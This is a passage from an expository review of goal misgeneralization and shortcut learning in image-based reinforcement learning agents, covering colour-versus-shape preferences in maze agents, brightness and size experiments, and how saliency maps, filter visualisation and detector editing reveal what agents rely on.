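One possible explanation is that training fixed how these agents respond to red but not how they respond to green. Under the scoring rule, the yellow line gets *r* + *g* + *s* points and the red gem gets *r*, so an agent takes the gem only if *g* is negative enough to outweigh *s*. The target had no green, so the sign of *g* would depend on the network's random starting weights and on the scenery. About half the agents could plausibly end up with a clearly negative *g*.

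Another test of the same agents fits this explanation. When they had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, some took the red line more than 80% of the time, which is more than a full preference for red would produce alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents were avoiding the other line and may have perceived it as a wall. If the explanation is right, the agents that chose the red gem over the yellow line should also be the ones that steer around green lines. Comparing the agents' scores on the two tests would check this without any new training.

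Colour alone would not account for all the results. Agent-1983, also trained on the red line, competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green, and slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, even though a blue line shares only its shape with the target.

### Whether to call it misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues present the yellow-line maze as an example of goal misgeneralization, provided the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". Training did not settle whether it was, since the reward was for reaching a yellow line and the test mazes contained none.

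Shah and colleagues define the intended goal by the function that scored the agent in training. That function still determines the correct behaviour in tasks like CoinRun, where the coin is moved but still present in the test, and when the arm reaches for a red cube with the red ball in view. It doesn't determine the correct choice between a yellow gem and a red line unless someone extends it after the fact. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had to extend it for their test mazes, where both objects end the episode but earn different rewards.

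The original 89% therefore seems more like a measurement of what the agent had learned than a failure. A person told only to "fetch the yellow line" might well bring back the yellow gem too.

The results with the green line make a stronger case. Agents that had about equal skill and identical training, apart from the random seed, made opposite choices. Whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines, some of those agents were competently pursuing the wrong one, and their training scores didn't show it. The designer hadn't said whether shape mattered, but a designer who had a definite preference and never tested for it would have had the same problem.

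### Other shapes and other colours

No work published from 2024 to 2026 seems to repeat the yellow-line test directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt a different maze from the same paper as that test, in which cheese always lies near one corner during training. That maze tests whether an agent learns a position, so it doesn't show whether the agent favours colour or shape.

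The closest later experiment is by Brown and Young. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, ring and diamond). The mazes were 8 squares wide, and each square covered 16 by 16 pixels so that the agents could see the shapes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or a shape that no agent had trained on.

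To summarise the choices, they gave each object an Elo score, as used to rank chess players. When two objects are paired, an agent should choose one that scores 400 points more ten times as often as the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. This figure also covers agents trained on two targets in turn or with distractors present. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training.

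Brown and Young also fitted a model that estimates how strongly each feature drives later choices. Roughly, a high number means that an agent trained on an object with this feature will go on to pursue other objects that have it. These are the numbers for the features of the training targets:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
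| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four shapes rank above every colour, but the diamond ranks below red and blue. The behaviour of individual agents matches this ranking. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls were also black, so the colour did little to distinguish the target.

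If Langosco and colleagues had used a red diamond and a red cross as targets, they could have reported a preference for colour from one experiment and for shape from the other. Their result concerns one yellow line, in mazes where it was often invisible. The diagonal line's poor result there is a little surprising, because a cross is two diagonal lines.

Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use a separate colour channel, and their black objects use none. This makes their comparison of colour with shape cleaner, but it also prevented them from observing the confusion between yellow and green that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. They also used a different network and trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that the many combinations of targets partly make up for using one seed. However, only three of the 12 agents trained on a cross, and in the smaller maze, changing the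 seed alone was enough to reverse an agent's choice.

The order of training also affects the balance between colour and shape. When Brown and Young trained the red-diamond agent further on a red cross, it came to value red even more, but it valued the cross much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Red already led it to the new target, so it would have gained little from learning the new shape.

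### Agents that learn words

An agent that has to follow instructions gets more information about which features matter. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) taught single words to an agent in a simulated 3D room. In each episode, the agent received a word and saw two objects. It earned 10 points for bumping into the object that matched the word and lost 10 for bumping into the other.

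The researchers borrowed their cue-conflict test from experiments with small children, who tend to assume that a new word refers to an object's shape. The agent learned ordinary colour and shape words, along with a nonsense word such as "dax", which always referred to, say, a black pencil. Black things and pencils never appeared in any other context. In the test, the agent received the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

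The agent's choice depended on the words it had learned. An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words strongly favoured the object with the matching colour. An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words also favoured colour. Hill and colleagues had to teach an agent 20 shape words and no colour words to get a clear preference for shape.

The balanced vocabulary provides the best evidence here for a general bias towards colour, because the agent had to use both kinds of feature to earn its rewards. Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent favours colour because it is directly present in the pixel values. But having eight words of each kind does not necessarily make colour and shape equally useful or equally hard to learn. The researchers also reported only the best 5 of 16 training runs, so the results provide little information about how much the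 bias varies between runs.

Image networks can show the opposite bias. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks trained on photographs favoured shape in the same kind of test. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because the photograph collection has many more categories based on shape than on colour. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) supports the idea that such a bias is learned. Simple networks developed a preference for shape from fairly few categories and examples, and the growth of this preference was closely tied to how fast their vocabulary grew.

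This makes it unlikely that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for either feature. The children's test at least measures a habit the agent acquired by learning many words. The maze agents had only one target and never had to distinguish it from another object, so they had no reason to form such a habit. Small details such as the background texture or the random seed could therefore determine which feature they followed.

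## Experiments that vary brightness, contrast and size

Dai and colleagues tested their arms in one dimmer light and beside one red cube. Testing only one level of each change can't show whether performance declines steadily as the change grows or holds up and then collapses. Psychologists who study human perception instead change one property of a picture in small steps and plot how often the observer responds correctly at each step. This plot, called a psychometric curve, is usually S-shaped, and the threshold is the value of the property at which the curve crosses a chosen level of performance. A flat curve means that the property makes no difference over the range tested.

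*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to models that take both images and text. The researchers showed each model patterns at a range of contrasts, ten times per condition, and set the threshold at the contrast where the model answered "yes" half the time.

These experiments can identify a cause only if they change one property at a time. Rasouli and colleagues scored their cluttered robot scenes using a measure from human vision research. The measure combines variation in colour, contrast and orientation into one score, which is a good indicator of how much a robot's performance will drop but can't show which of the three properties is responsible.

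Researchers can plot two different curves for agents that learn from reward. For the first, they train a new agent at each brightness and test it at that same brightness, which shows what an agent can learn from such pictures. For the second, they train an agent at one brightness and test it at others, which shows what it came to rely on, so only this curve can reveal a shortcut. Selder and colleagues measured both, calling them "performance" and "robustness".

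### A muscle-driven arm in shades of grey

Selder and colleagues tested whether the way a scene is drawn biases simulated users, which designers hope to use to test interfaces. They trained 247 of these agents for about 12 hours each. Each agent controls a simulated human arm by activating its muscles, and receives greyscale images of 120 by 80 pixels, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

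In the pointing task, the agent has four seconds to bring its fingertip into a target and hold it there. The target appears at a random position within a 30 cm square in front of the agent. In the tracking task, the agent follows a moving target for ten seconds, and its score is the average distance between fingertip and target. The reward depends on the distance to the target throughout training, so these agents get much more guidance than the Jaco arm, which received no reward until it reached the ball.

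The researchers set the brightness of the background, the distractor and the "task-relevant objects" separately. The last group includes the target and the arm, so changing the target's brightness also changes the arm's. A drop in performance could therefore come from trouble finding either one.

Some agents trained without a distractor, some with a static one of the same shape as the target, and some with a moving one. The last two groups had the distractor in view from the start of training, whereas for the Jaco and Fetch arms the red cube first appeared in the test.

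### Performance at the trained brightness

Without a distractor, the agents learned to track at every brightness combination and succeeded in 70% to 100% of pointing trials. Surprisingly, pointing worked best when the target and the background had similar brightness settings. Black on black gave the best results in both tasks, but white on white was among the worst for pointing.

A black target on a black background would be invisible if every pixel were zero, so the simulator's lighting presumably gave the target some shading or highlights. If so, the brightness settings are a poor guide to the contrast in the image that the network receives, and the results may not show that low contrast with the background helps.

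The individual pointing scores are also imprecise, because each agent had only 20 trials. An agent that succeeded in 14 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. Trends across many agents are more reliable.

A static distractor did more harm the closer its brightness was to the target's. Tracking required a higher contrast between the two than pointing did. In the pointing task, the target and the distractor had the same shape and neither moved, so brightness was the only way to tell them apart. The agents that struggled here had trouble making a distinction that the reward depended on, so they were not following a shortcut. Selder and colleagues did not report a wrong-object rate, so it's unclear how often the arms went to the distractor.

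When the distractor moved, its brightness made almost no difference to pointing. Selder and colleagues attribute this to the extra cue from motion, which makes sense for a still target beside a moving distractor but less sense for tracking. In tracking, contrast mattered a great deal when the distractor stood still, even though the target's motion should have separated the two. Contrast mattered little when the distractor also moved, even though it mirrored the target's path.

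The difference may come from the input, because the agents received a single image in static conditions and a tenth of a second of images in moving conditions. If the tracking agents with a static distractor received only single images, they couldn't detect motion.

Low contrast with the background is not always a problem. In *STARWM* (2026), Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated figure walk in front of randomly changing video frames. The agent earned a return of 890 when they dulled the figure's colours to match the background, compared with about 850 with the original colours. One component of the agent learns which parts of the image respond to its actions, which gives it another way to find the figure. In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024), however, a simulated robot copied the movements of an expert's arm but ignored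 the brown block it was supposed to move. The paper attributes this to the similar colour of the table, but does not report a test with a block of another colour.

### Robustness to new brightnesses

The black-on-black agents were the least robust. Agents performed best in new conditions that kept the same order of brightness as in training. An agent trained on a dark target against a lighter background performed fairly well in other dark-on-light scenes, and one trained on the reverse performed better in light-on-dark scenes.

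A simple filter that subtracts the background's brightness from the target's would produce this pattern. The numbers below are an illustration, since Selder and colleagues did not inspect the networks:

| Scene | Target | Background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Everything brighter | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Same order, lower contrast | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
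| Order reversed | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 |

The extra brightness in the second scene would not affect an agent that has learned to reach for a strongly negative difference. The agent would have a weaker signal in the third scene and nothing to reach for in the last.

Selder and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on this order rather than on absolute values, but their results with distractors are less clear. Keeping the target darker than the distractor helped, but agents also did worse when the target's own brightness differed too much from its training value. When the distractor moved, its brightness hardly mattered, while the target's still did. These agents seem to have learned roughly how bright the target should be, as well as whether it should be darker or lighter than its surroundings.

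Motion made the agents less sensitive to brightness, but it could also be a shortcut. An agent trained to point at a target beside a moving distractor might learn to point at whatever stays still. The robustness tests changed only brightness, so they could not detect this. Testing the agents with a stationary distractor would show whether they rely on motion.

### The non-zero pixel rule

Selder and colleagues did not directly test their suggestion that the black-on-black agents treat every non-zero pixel as part of an object, but their robustness results can be used to partially check it.

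An agent that follows this rule should fail when the background is grey, because every pixel then counts as object. Brightening the target and arm against a black background should do no harm, since their pixels were already above zero. Selder and colleagues report that departures from black in either the objects or the background sharply reduced success, so the strict rule doesn't explain why brighter objects would be a problem.

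An agent that follows a looser version of the rule might be affected by brightness. Suppose the shading on a black target gives pixel values of about 0.02. A network would need large weights to respond to such a faint signal, and a target with a brightness of 0.5 would then produce a response 25 times as strong as any in training. The arm might overshoot or move erratically even though the target was easier to see. Recording the arm's path would help detect this, as would feeding the network the same images with every non-zero pixel set to one value. An agent that follows the strict rule should behave the same on both sets of images.

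Another weakness is the small number of training seeds. Selder and colleagues trained their first pointing agents, those without distractors, with three seeds per configuration. They found minimal differences between seeds and used one seed for the rest. If they compared only performance in the trained scenes, the agents could still differ in robustness. The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek performed similarly in training but made opposite choices when the colours changed.

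### Target size and the speed of learning

Selder and colleagues kept the size and shape of their objects fixed. The best-known experiment on size is much older and comes from *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018), a virtual psychology laboratory in which an agent stands before a large screen and responds by looking at things on it. Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, then a leading agent, which received images of 84 by 84 pixels.

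The researchers first measured how small a ring with a gap could get before the agent couldn't tell which way the gap faced. The task became harder when the agent got at least 75% right and easier when it got less than 50% right. The agent's accuracy followed the same S-shaped curve as a person's, but its eyesight was worse, even when the person viewed the screen at the same low resolution. The only human observer was one of the researchers. Because the agent practised on all these sizes during training, the curve shows what it could learn to see, but not how an agent trained on one size would handle another.

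In the next experiment, the agent had to look at a letter E that appeared in one of two places. One version used a large E and the other a small one. The agent eventually performed perfectly on both, but it learned the version with the large E faster.

The researchers then put two objects on the screen. Looking at the left one earned a reward of 2 and looking at the right one, the lure, earned 1. Either choice ended the trial. When the two objects were the same size, the agent tended to learn to choose the left one. When the lure was larger, it tended to settle on the lure, and so earned half the possible reward.

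Leibo and colleagues think this happens because of how convolutional networks learn. Training adds up the corrections to each filter from every position in the image. An object twice as wide and twice as tall covers four times as many pixels, so it can contribute a larger total correction, and the network learns about it sooner. An agent that finds a decent reward early may then stop exploring before it finds the better one.

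But the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. On this platform, an agent finds an object when the centre of its gaze enters the object's area. If that area grew with the picture, an untrained agent looking around at random would find a large object more often and get more rewards to learn from. It might then learn to find a large target faster even if the target were invisible.

The researchers also gave UNREAL images with more detail in the centre, which makes whatever the agent is looking at appear larger. This improved its scores on all eight levels of a laser tag game. The result fits their account of size, although a sharper view of an opponent would probably help in laser tag for other reasons.

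### Later experiments on size

In *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent called Dreamer to move the tip of a simulated arm to a target drawn in the image, and varied only the size of the drawing. The reward depended on the distance to the target, whatever its size. The agent also learned from a million steps of recorded experience, so the target's size could not affect how often it came across a reward by accident. Dreamer still struggled when the target was less than five pixels across, and with a one-pixel target it did about as badly as with no visible target.

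The cause in this case is fairly clear. Dreamer learns a compressed description of the scene by redrawing the image from it, and each pixel counts equally towards the error. A disc five pixels across covers about 20 pixels, so leaving it out adds only about 20 pixels' worth of error. When Ferraro and colleagues gave the target as coordinates instead, they could increase its weight in the error, and the agent learned the task once the weight was high enough. This explanation does not cover the Jaco, Fetch and maze agents, which did not learn by redrawing images.

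Zhang and colleagues found that an agent retains less information about a small object when a larger one is beside it. They trained a later version of the agent, DreamerV3, on scenes with a large and a small shape in front of changing video frames, then tried to read the objects' properties from its compressed description. They could identify the small object's shape only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They could identify the larger object's shape much more often.

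In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues halved the height and width of a simulated walking figure. On a plain background, the agents learned about as well as before. With random video frames behind the figure, however, shrinking it reduced the return of their own agent from about 850 to 350.

Size also affected learning in a version of the video game Pong. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), agents needed about 3 million steps to learn the normal game, 2 million when the ball was twice as large, and 5 million when the ball and paddles were smaller. Each figure is an average over three agents. A larger ball is easier to hit as well as to see, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

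### Size compared with colour

These experiments show that size affects how quickly an agent learns about an object and whether it detects a small one at all. They don't show that a trained agent uses size to recognise its target. Researchers have tested whether agents use colour by training an agent on one target and then offering it objects of other colours. To test size in the same way, they would offer the agent several objects of the target's colour that differ only in size.

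*Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* comes closest to such a test. Its robot seemed to pick at random between its blue target box and a larger blue one, but it used a pre-trained image network, and a network trained from scratch might behave differently. So when Dai and colleagues conclude that the Jaco arm detected "large red components", they have good evidence for "red" but very little for "large".

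The lure in *Psychlab* doesn't fill this gap because choosing it earned a reward, so an agent that chose it had correctly learned that it was worth something. An agent would have no such reason to settle on a large distractor that was never rewarded during training, and a distractor that first appeared in the test could not have affected what the agent learned.

Networks can retain information about size. Zhang and colleagues had DreamerV3 predict 15 steps ahead in scenes with one object and random video backgrounds, then tried to identify the object's colour, size and shape from the prediction. They got the colour right 99.7% of the time, the size 87% and the shape 29%, where guessing would give 25% for colour and shape and 33% for size. These figures show which properties were available to the agent, but it received no reward, so they don't show which ones it would have used to choose between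 two objects.

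## Looking inside the agent: saliency maps, filters and edits

A distractor test can only reveal a shortcut that someone has thought of. Dai and colleagues thought of a red cube, but an agent might also rely on a shadow or a table edge that nobody would think to change. Researchers therefore also examine trained networks directly to find out which parts of the image they use.

### Covering the image one patch at a time

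The simplest kind of saliency map comes from covering a small patch of the image and measuring how much the network's output changes. Doing this at every position produces a map. Dai and colleagues define the saliency at position (*m*, *n*) as

S(*m*, *n*) = ‖F(*x*) − F(*x*′)‖

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ is the same image with a patch around (*m*, *n*) covered, and F is the list of scores from which the network computes the probability of each action. The bars stand for the straight-line distance between the lists for the two images.

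Suppose a network gives the five possible speeds of one joint the scores 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. If covering the ball changes them to 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, the saliency there is √11, or about 3.3. If covering a piece of floor only lowers the last score to 2.9, the saliency there is 0.1.

The result depends on what replaces the patch. A grey square can look like a grey object, so Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred the patch instead. When Dai and colleagues tried this on their robot arms, some agents confused the blurred spot with the target. The team switched to filling a circle five pixels in radius with the same part of an image averaged over many frames, to approximate what the agent would see without the object. Even this isn't quite neutral, because the ball was somewhere in the scene in those frames and presumably left a faint red haze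 in the average.

Even an ideal cover would show only where the important pixels are. If the ball is about five pixels wide, the covering circle hides its colour, outline and size at once. The saliency map would therefore look much the same for an agent that detects anything red as for one that recognises a red ball.

Covering one patch at a time can also miss a cue that appears twice. Suppose an arm moves left whenever there is red in the left half of the image, and the red ball and the red cube are both there. Covering either one leaves the other visible, so the output doesn't change and both get a saliency of zero, even though the arm responds only to red.

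### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can reveal a shortcut by building one into three Atari games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders). They trained agents to copy an expert agent's choices, and added a few pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely action. An agent could do well by reading those pixels. Control agents saw random values there, so they had to use the game itself.

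After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games.

The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 15 students chose the agent that read the hints and 11 chose the control agent. With the maps, 8 chose the agent that read the hints and 18 chose the control agent. The students always saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement may come from a second viewing.

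The shortcut was invisible in the agents' behaviour only because nobody changed the scene. Scrambling the hint pixels would presumably have exposed it at once. The experiment was also an easy case for saliency maps, because the hints were away from the ball and the paddle. It would be harder to use a saliency map to tell whether an agent relies on a red ball's colour or its shape, since both are in the same place.

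### Equal failures with different maps

Dai and colleagues found that their saliency maps did not always agree with their distractor tests. Of two Jaco agents trained without randomisation, the one with only a camera had a lot of saliency on the red cube, while the one that also received joint readings had very little. Yet both lost more than 70 percentage points when the cube was present.

This comparison is imperfect because the maps come from the best seed in each condition, while the losses are averages over five seeds. The mismatch still seems real, because the two agents scored 18% and 20% in the test with nine cube positions, which also used the best seeds.

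The evidence for the other mismatch they report is weaker. Among the Fetch agents trained with randomisation, the one with joint readings had saliency on the cube and the one without had none. Yet the agents without joint readings lost more on average. However, the best seeds scored almost the same over nine positions, at 49% and 50%.

One possible reason for the Jaco result is that each map shows a single frame. An agent might respond to the ball in that frame and to the cube a few steps later. Another possible reason is the agents' memory, which carries information from earlier frames, so covering an object in one frame doesn't remove everything the network has registered about it. Averaging the maps over whole episodes, and separating successes from failures, would help to check both explanations.

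Some maps are also hard to read. The randomised Jaco agent without joint readings had to find its own arm in the image, but the saliency around the arm was faint and easy to overlook. Dai and colleagues had compared three saliency methods and chosen this one because they found its maps the easiest to interpret. That is a weak reason to trust the method, since a map can look sensible and still misrepresent what the network does.

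### Turning a map into a prediction

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment to test it.

They propose stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it. The claim should name the salient object, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and the behaviour this leads to. The researcher then changes the game and checks whether the prediction holds. They tested three claims this way about agents they had trained themselves, using versions of Atari games that let them set object positions and the displayed score directly.

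The first claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel tends to be salient, so researchers had inferred that agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when they moved it left and strengthened when they moved it right, and it didn't return to its original pattern when they moved the ball and paddle as well. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was. They measured only saliency in this test, not where the agent sent the ball, so an agent might still aim at the moved tunnel.

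The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's rewards to some extent, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For one of the saliency methods, the change in reward correlated only weakly with the change in saliency (between 0.04 and 0.27).

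The map was partly a success, although Atrey and colleagues treat this as a failure. It correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, which few people would have guessed, but it couldn't show which changes to the score would do the most harm.

The last claim, which had seemed obvious from watching the maps, was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of play, the researchers found at most weak correlations between distance and saliency, positive for some enemies and negative for others. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were close to zero. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them.

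Saliency maps have remained popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use them, most with experiments on Atari games.

Newer work also tests the maps themselves. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues kept only the parts of an image that a map marked as important, replaced the rest with background and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. With maps made by the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, the agent chose the same action in only 17% of cases in Super Mario Bros and 45% in the submarine game Seaquest. With the paper's own method, which trains a second network to produce the maps, the figures were 96% and nearly 100%.

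This comparison favours the new method because it is trained to produce maps that preserve the agent's action. A map can also score well by keeping almost the whole image. One older method preserved the action in 81% of the Super Mario cases with maps that hardly singled out any part of the image.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents playing Pong relied on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball, although an agent that plays well seems to be tracking the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated (0.996), and an agent can position its own paddle by copying the opponent.

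The researchers discovered this with an agent designed to be readable. It receives a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In the example they inspected, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

They then tested ordinary agents that learn from pixels. These agents dropped to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible but still playing. The saliency maps had not clearly shown this weakness, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which all seem sensible to watch.

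The maps correctly included the opponent's paddle among the salient objects. But people already have reason to expect the ball to matter, and could easily dismiss the paddle as useful context. Training doesn't determine how much the agent relies on each object, just as it doesn't determine how much an agent relies on a red ball's colour or shape. Both objects will be salient unless the agent almost ignores one of them, and the map doesn't show how badly the agent would play if one disappeared.

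Hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, which might disrupt even an agent that never relied on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues therefore made a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that changing the opponent's behaviour lowers performance, just as hiding the opponent does. The paper also reports that agents failed on other games with changed colours or simpler rules, whichever learning algorithm had trained them, although people adapt easily to these changes.

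Removing the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and retraining the agent solved the problem. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. The same fix isn't available for an agent that learns from pixels, because it has no such list to edit.

Greydanus and colleagues had earlier inferred something different about their own Pong agent, that it had learned a fixed winning routine against a predictable opponent. They based this on the fact that almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. But their agent had a memory, and their method blurred only the latest frame. An agent that remembered the ball's path might hardly react to the blur even if it depended on the ball completely. Atrey and colleagues list the inference about a fixed routine among the claims that nobody had tested.

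### Maps checked against behaviour

Beylier and colleagues follow the advice of Atrey and colleagues. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average the totals over 50 images and track them through training. They then test the hypotheses they draw from these totals by changing the game, and repeat the main results with three other saliency methods.

The Breakout experiment compared four learning algorithms, with ten agents each. Two of them, DQN and a variant of it, learn to predict the return of each action. The other two, A2C and proximal policy optimisation, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Late in training, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in the first group and about 20% in the second. If saliency shows what an agent relies on, changing the colour of the bricks should hurt the first group more.

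After the colour change, the DQN agents and their variant lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while the others played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is good evidence that saliency can predict a failure caused by a colour change, at least when the difference in saliency is large. It also shows that agents playing the same game can differ in their sensitivity to colour depending on how they learn.

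The researchers also trained agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that never affected the reward. At the end of training, this distractor still had some saliency. When tested with only one of the two balls within reach, the agents mostly chose the rewarded ball but sometimes went for the distractor. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences, so they must have told the balls apart by something other than colour, perhaps movement. Hitting the distractor carried no penalty, which may be why training never fully removed the habit.

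Another experiment is relevant to the idea that joint readings let an agent manage with cruder vision. A simulated human arm had to press whichever of four coloured buttons a screen indicated. When the buttons stayed in place, the joint readings were more salient than the image. When the researchers randomly moved the buttons by up to 10 cm during training, the buttons in the image became more salient. But the agents trained with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for the others, so this compares agents that had learned the task with agents that mostly had not.

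### Pictures of what a filter detects

Saliency maps show where an agent's cue is, and activation maximisation is meant to show what the cue looks like. It starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen filter respond more strongly, which produces a picture of what the filter responds to.

Dai and colleagues used 20 steps per picture, with blurring and random shifts to suppress meaningless fine patterns. In the Fetch agents trained without randomisation, many second-layer filters produced red pictures, as did the output that predicts future reward. This fits the conclusion from the distractor tests that these agents found the ball mainly by its colour.

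The randomised agents had some filters that responded to edges and others whose pictures resembled the red ball surrounded by blue-green. The second kind would respond more to a red ball than to an entirely red table, which supports the idea that randomising the surroundings made the agents learn something about the ball's size or outline. These filters appeared in both robots, so Dai and colleagues doubt that the Jaco's green floor caused them. But the floor changed colour throughout the randomised training, so the filters' presence in both robots doesn't rule out an effect of the green floor on the Jaco agents trained without randomisation.

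A red picture shows that a filter responds to red, but the agent's movements may not depend on that filter. Researchers can check by setting the filter's output to zero and testing the agent again. Dai and colleagues did this for every filter in both layers. One filter in a randomised Jaco agent looked dead because its picture was almost black, but removing it lowered the success rate from 81% to 72%. The 81% probably comes from a test with noise added to the images, since agents of this kind reached nearly every ball without noise.

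Removing any single filter from a Fetch agent had almost no effect, perhaps because several red filters do the same job. Dai and colleagues ran these tests only on ordinary and noisy scenes, without the red cube, so the tests don't show whether the red filters lead an arm to the cube.

Activation maximisation worked much less well in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges obstacles in randomly generated levels to reach a coin. Researchers who examined a CoinRun agent in 2020 got only featureless clouds of colour from every layer after the first. They tried several variations of the method and retrained the agent with more varied graphics, but neither helped.

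They think this happened because the game takes very little visual skill. An agent can recognise an object from a small arrangement of pixels that appears nowhere else in the game. Suppose a filter detects coins by a few yellow pixels next to a brown one. Within the game, it responds only to coins. But activation maximisation searches all possible images, including many patterns that repeat that arrangement and excite the filter more than any coin would. The search ends at one of those patterns, which looks like nothing in particular. If this explanation is right, the method is least informative about the crude cues that make good shortcuts.

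### Cutting a detector out of the network

The researchers made more progress in CoinRun with attribution, which divides one of the network's outputs among the detectors in a hidden layer. They used the output that predicts the agent's chance of reaching the coin. The method gradually increases the layer's activity from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each detector contributes to the change in the prediction. To find out what a detector responds to, they looked at the game frames that activated it most. They identified detectors for coins, enemies and buzzsaws (spinning blades that kill the agent).

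Attribution also helped explain mistakes. At one point, the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network treated a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. At another, it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network treated the agent's own crouching grey-blue figure as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so a test of success rates would have missed them.

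To check that they had identified the buzzsaw detector correctly, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that the detector's signal had no effect. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed because of each hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
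| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw detector cut | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy detector cut | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made failures caused by buzzsaws about 34 times as common without increasing other kinds of failure. The second edit also increased failures caused by enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

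The last row shows how often the original agent fails when it can't see buzzsaws. Cutting the detector raised buzzsaw failures by 12.4 percentage points, and making buzzsaws invisible raised them by 31.8. The edit therefore removed only about 39% of the benefit of seeing buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways to detect them. When the researchers repeated the editing procedure, they could remove at most about half of the benefit before the agent's other abilities suffered.

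Editing a network might not remove a colour shortcut. An arm's network might have several detectors for red objects, so the arm could still go to the cube after an edit removed the most obvious one. The edited agent would have to pass the distractor test again.

### What inspection adds to a distractor test

When an agent fails in the presence of a distractor, its image layers may have discarded the feature it needed, or its later layers may have ignored a feature that was still available. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by freezing the image layers and retraining only the later ones in the new conditions. If the agent regains any performance, the image layers were already providing the information needed for that improvement.

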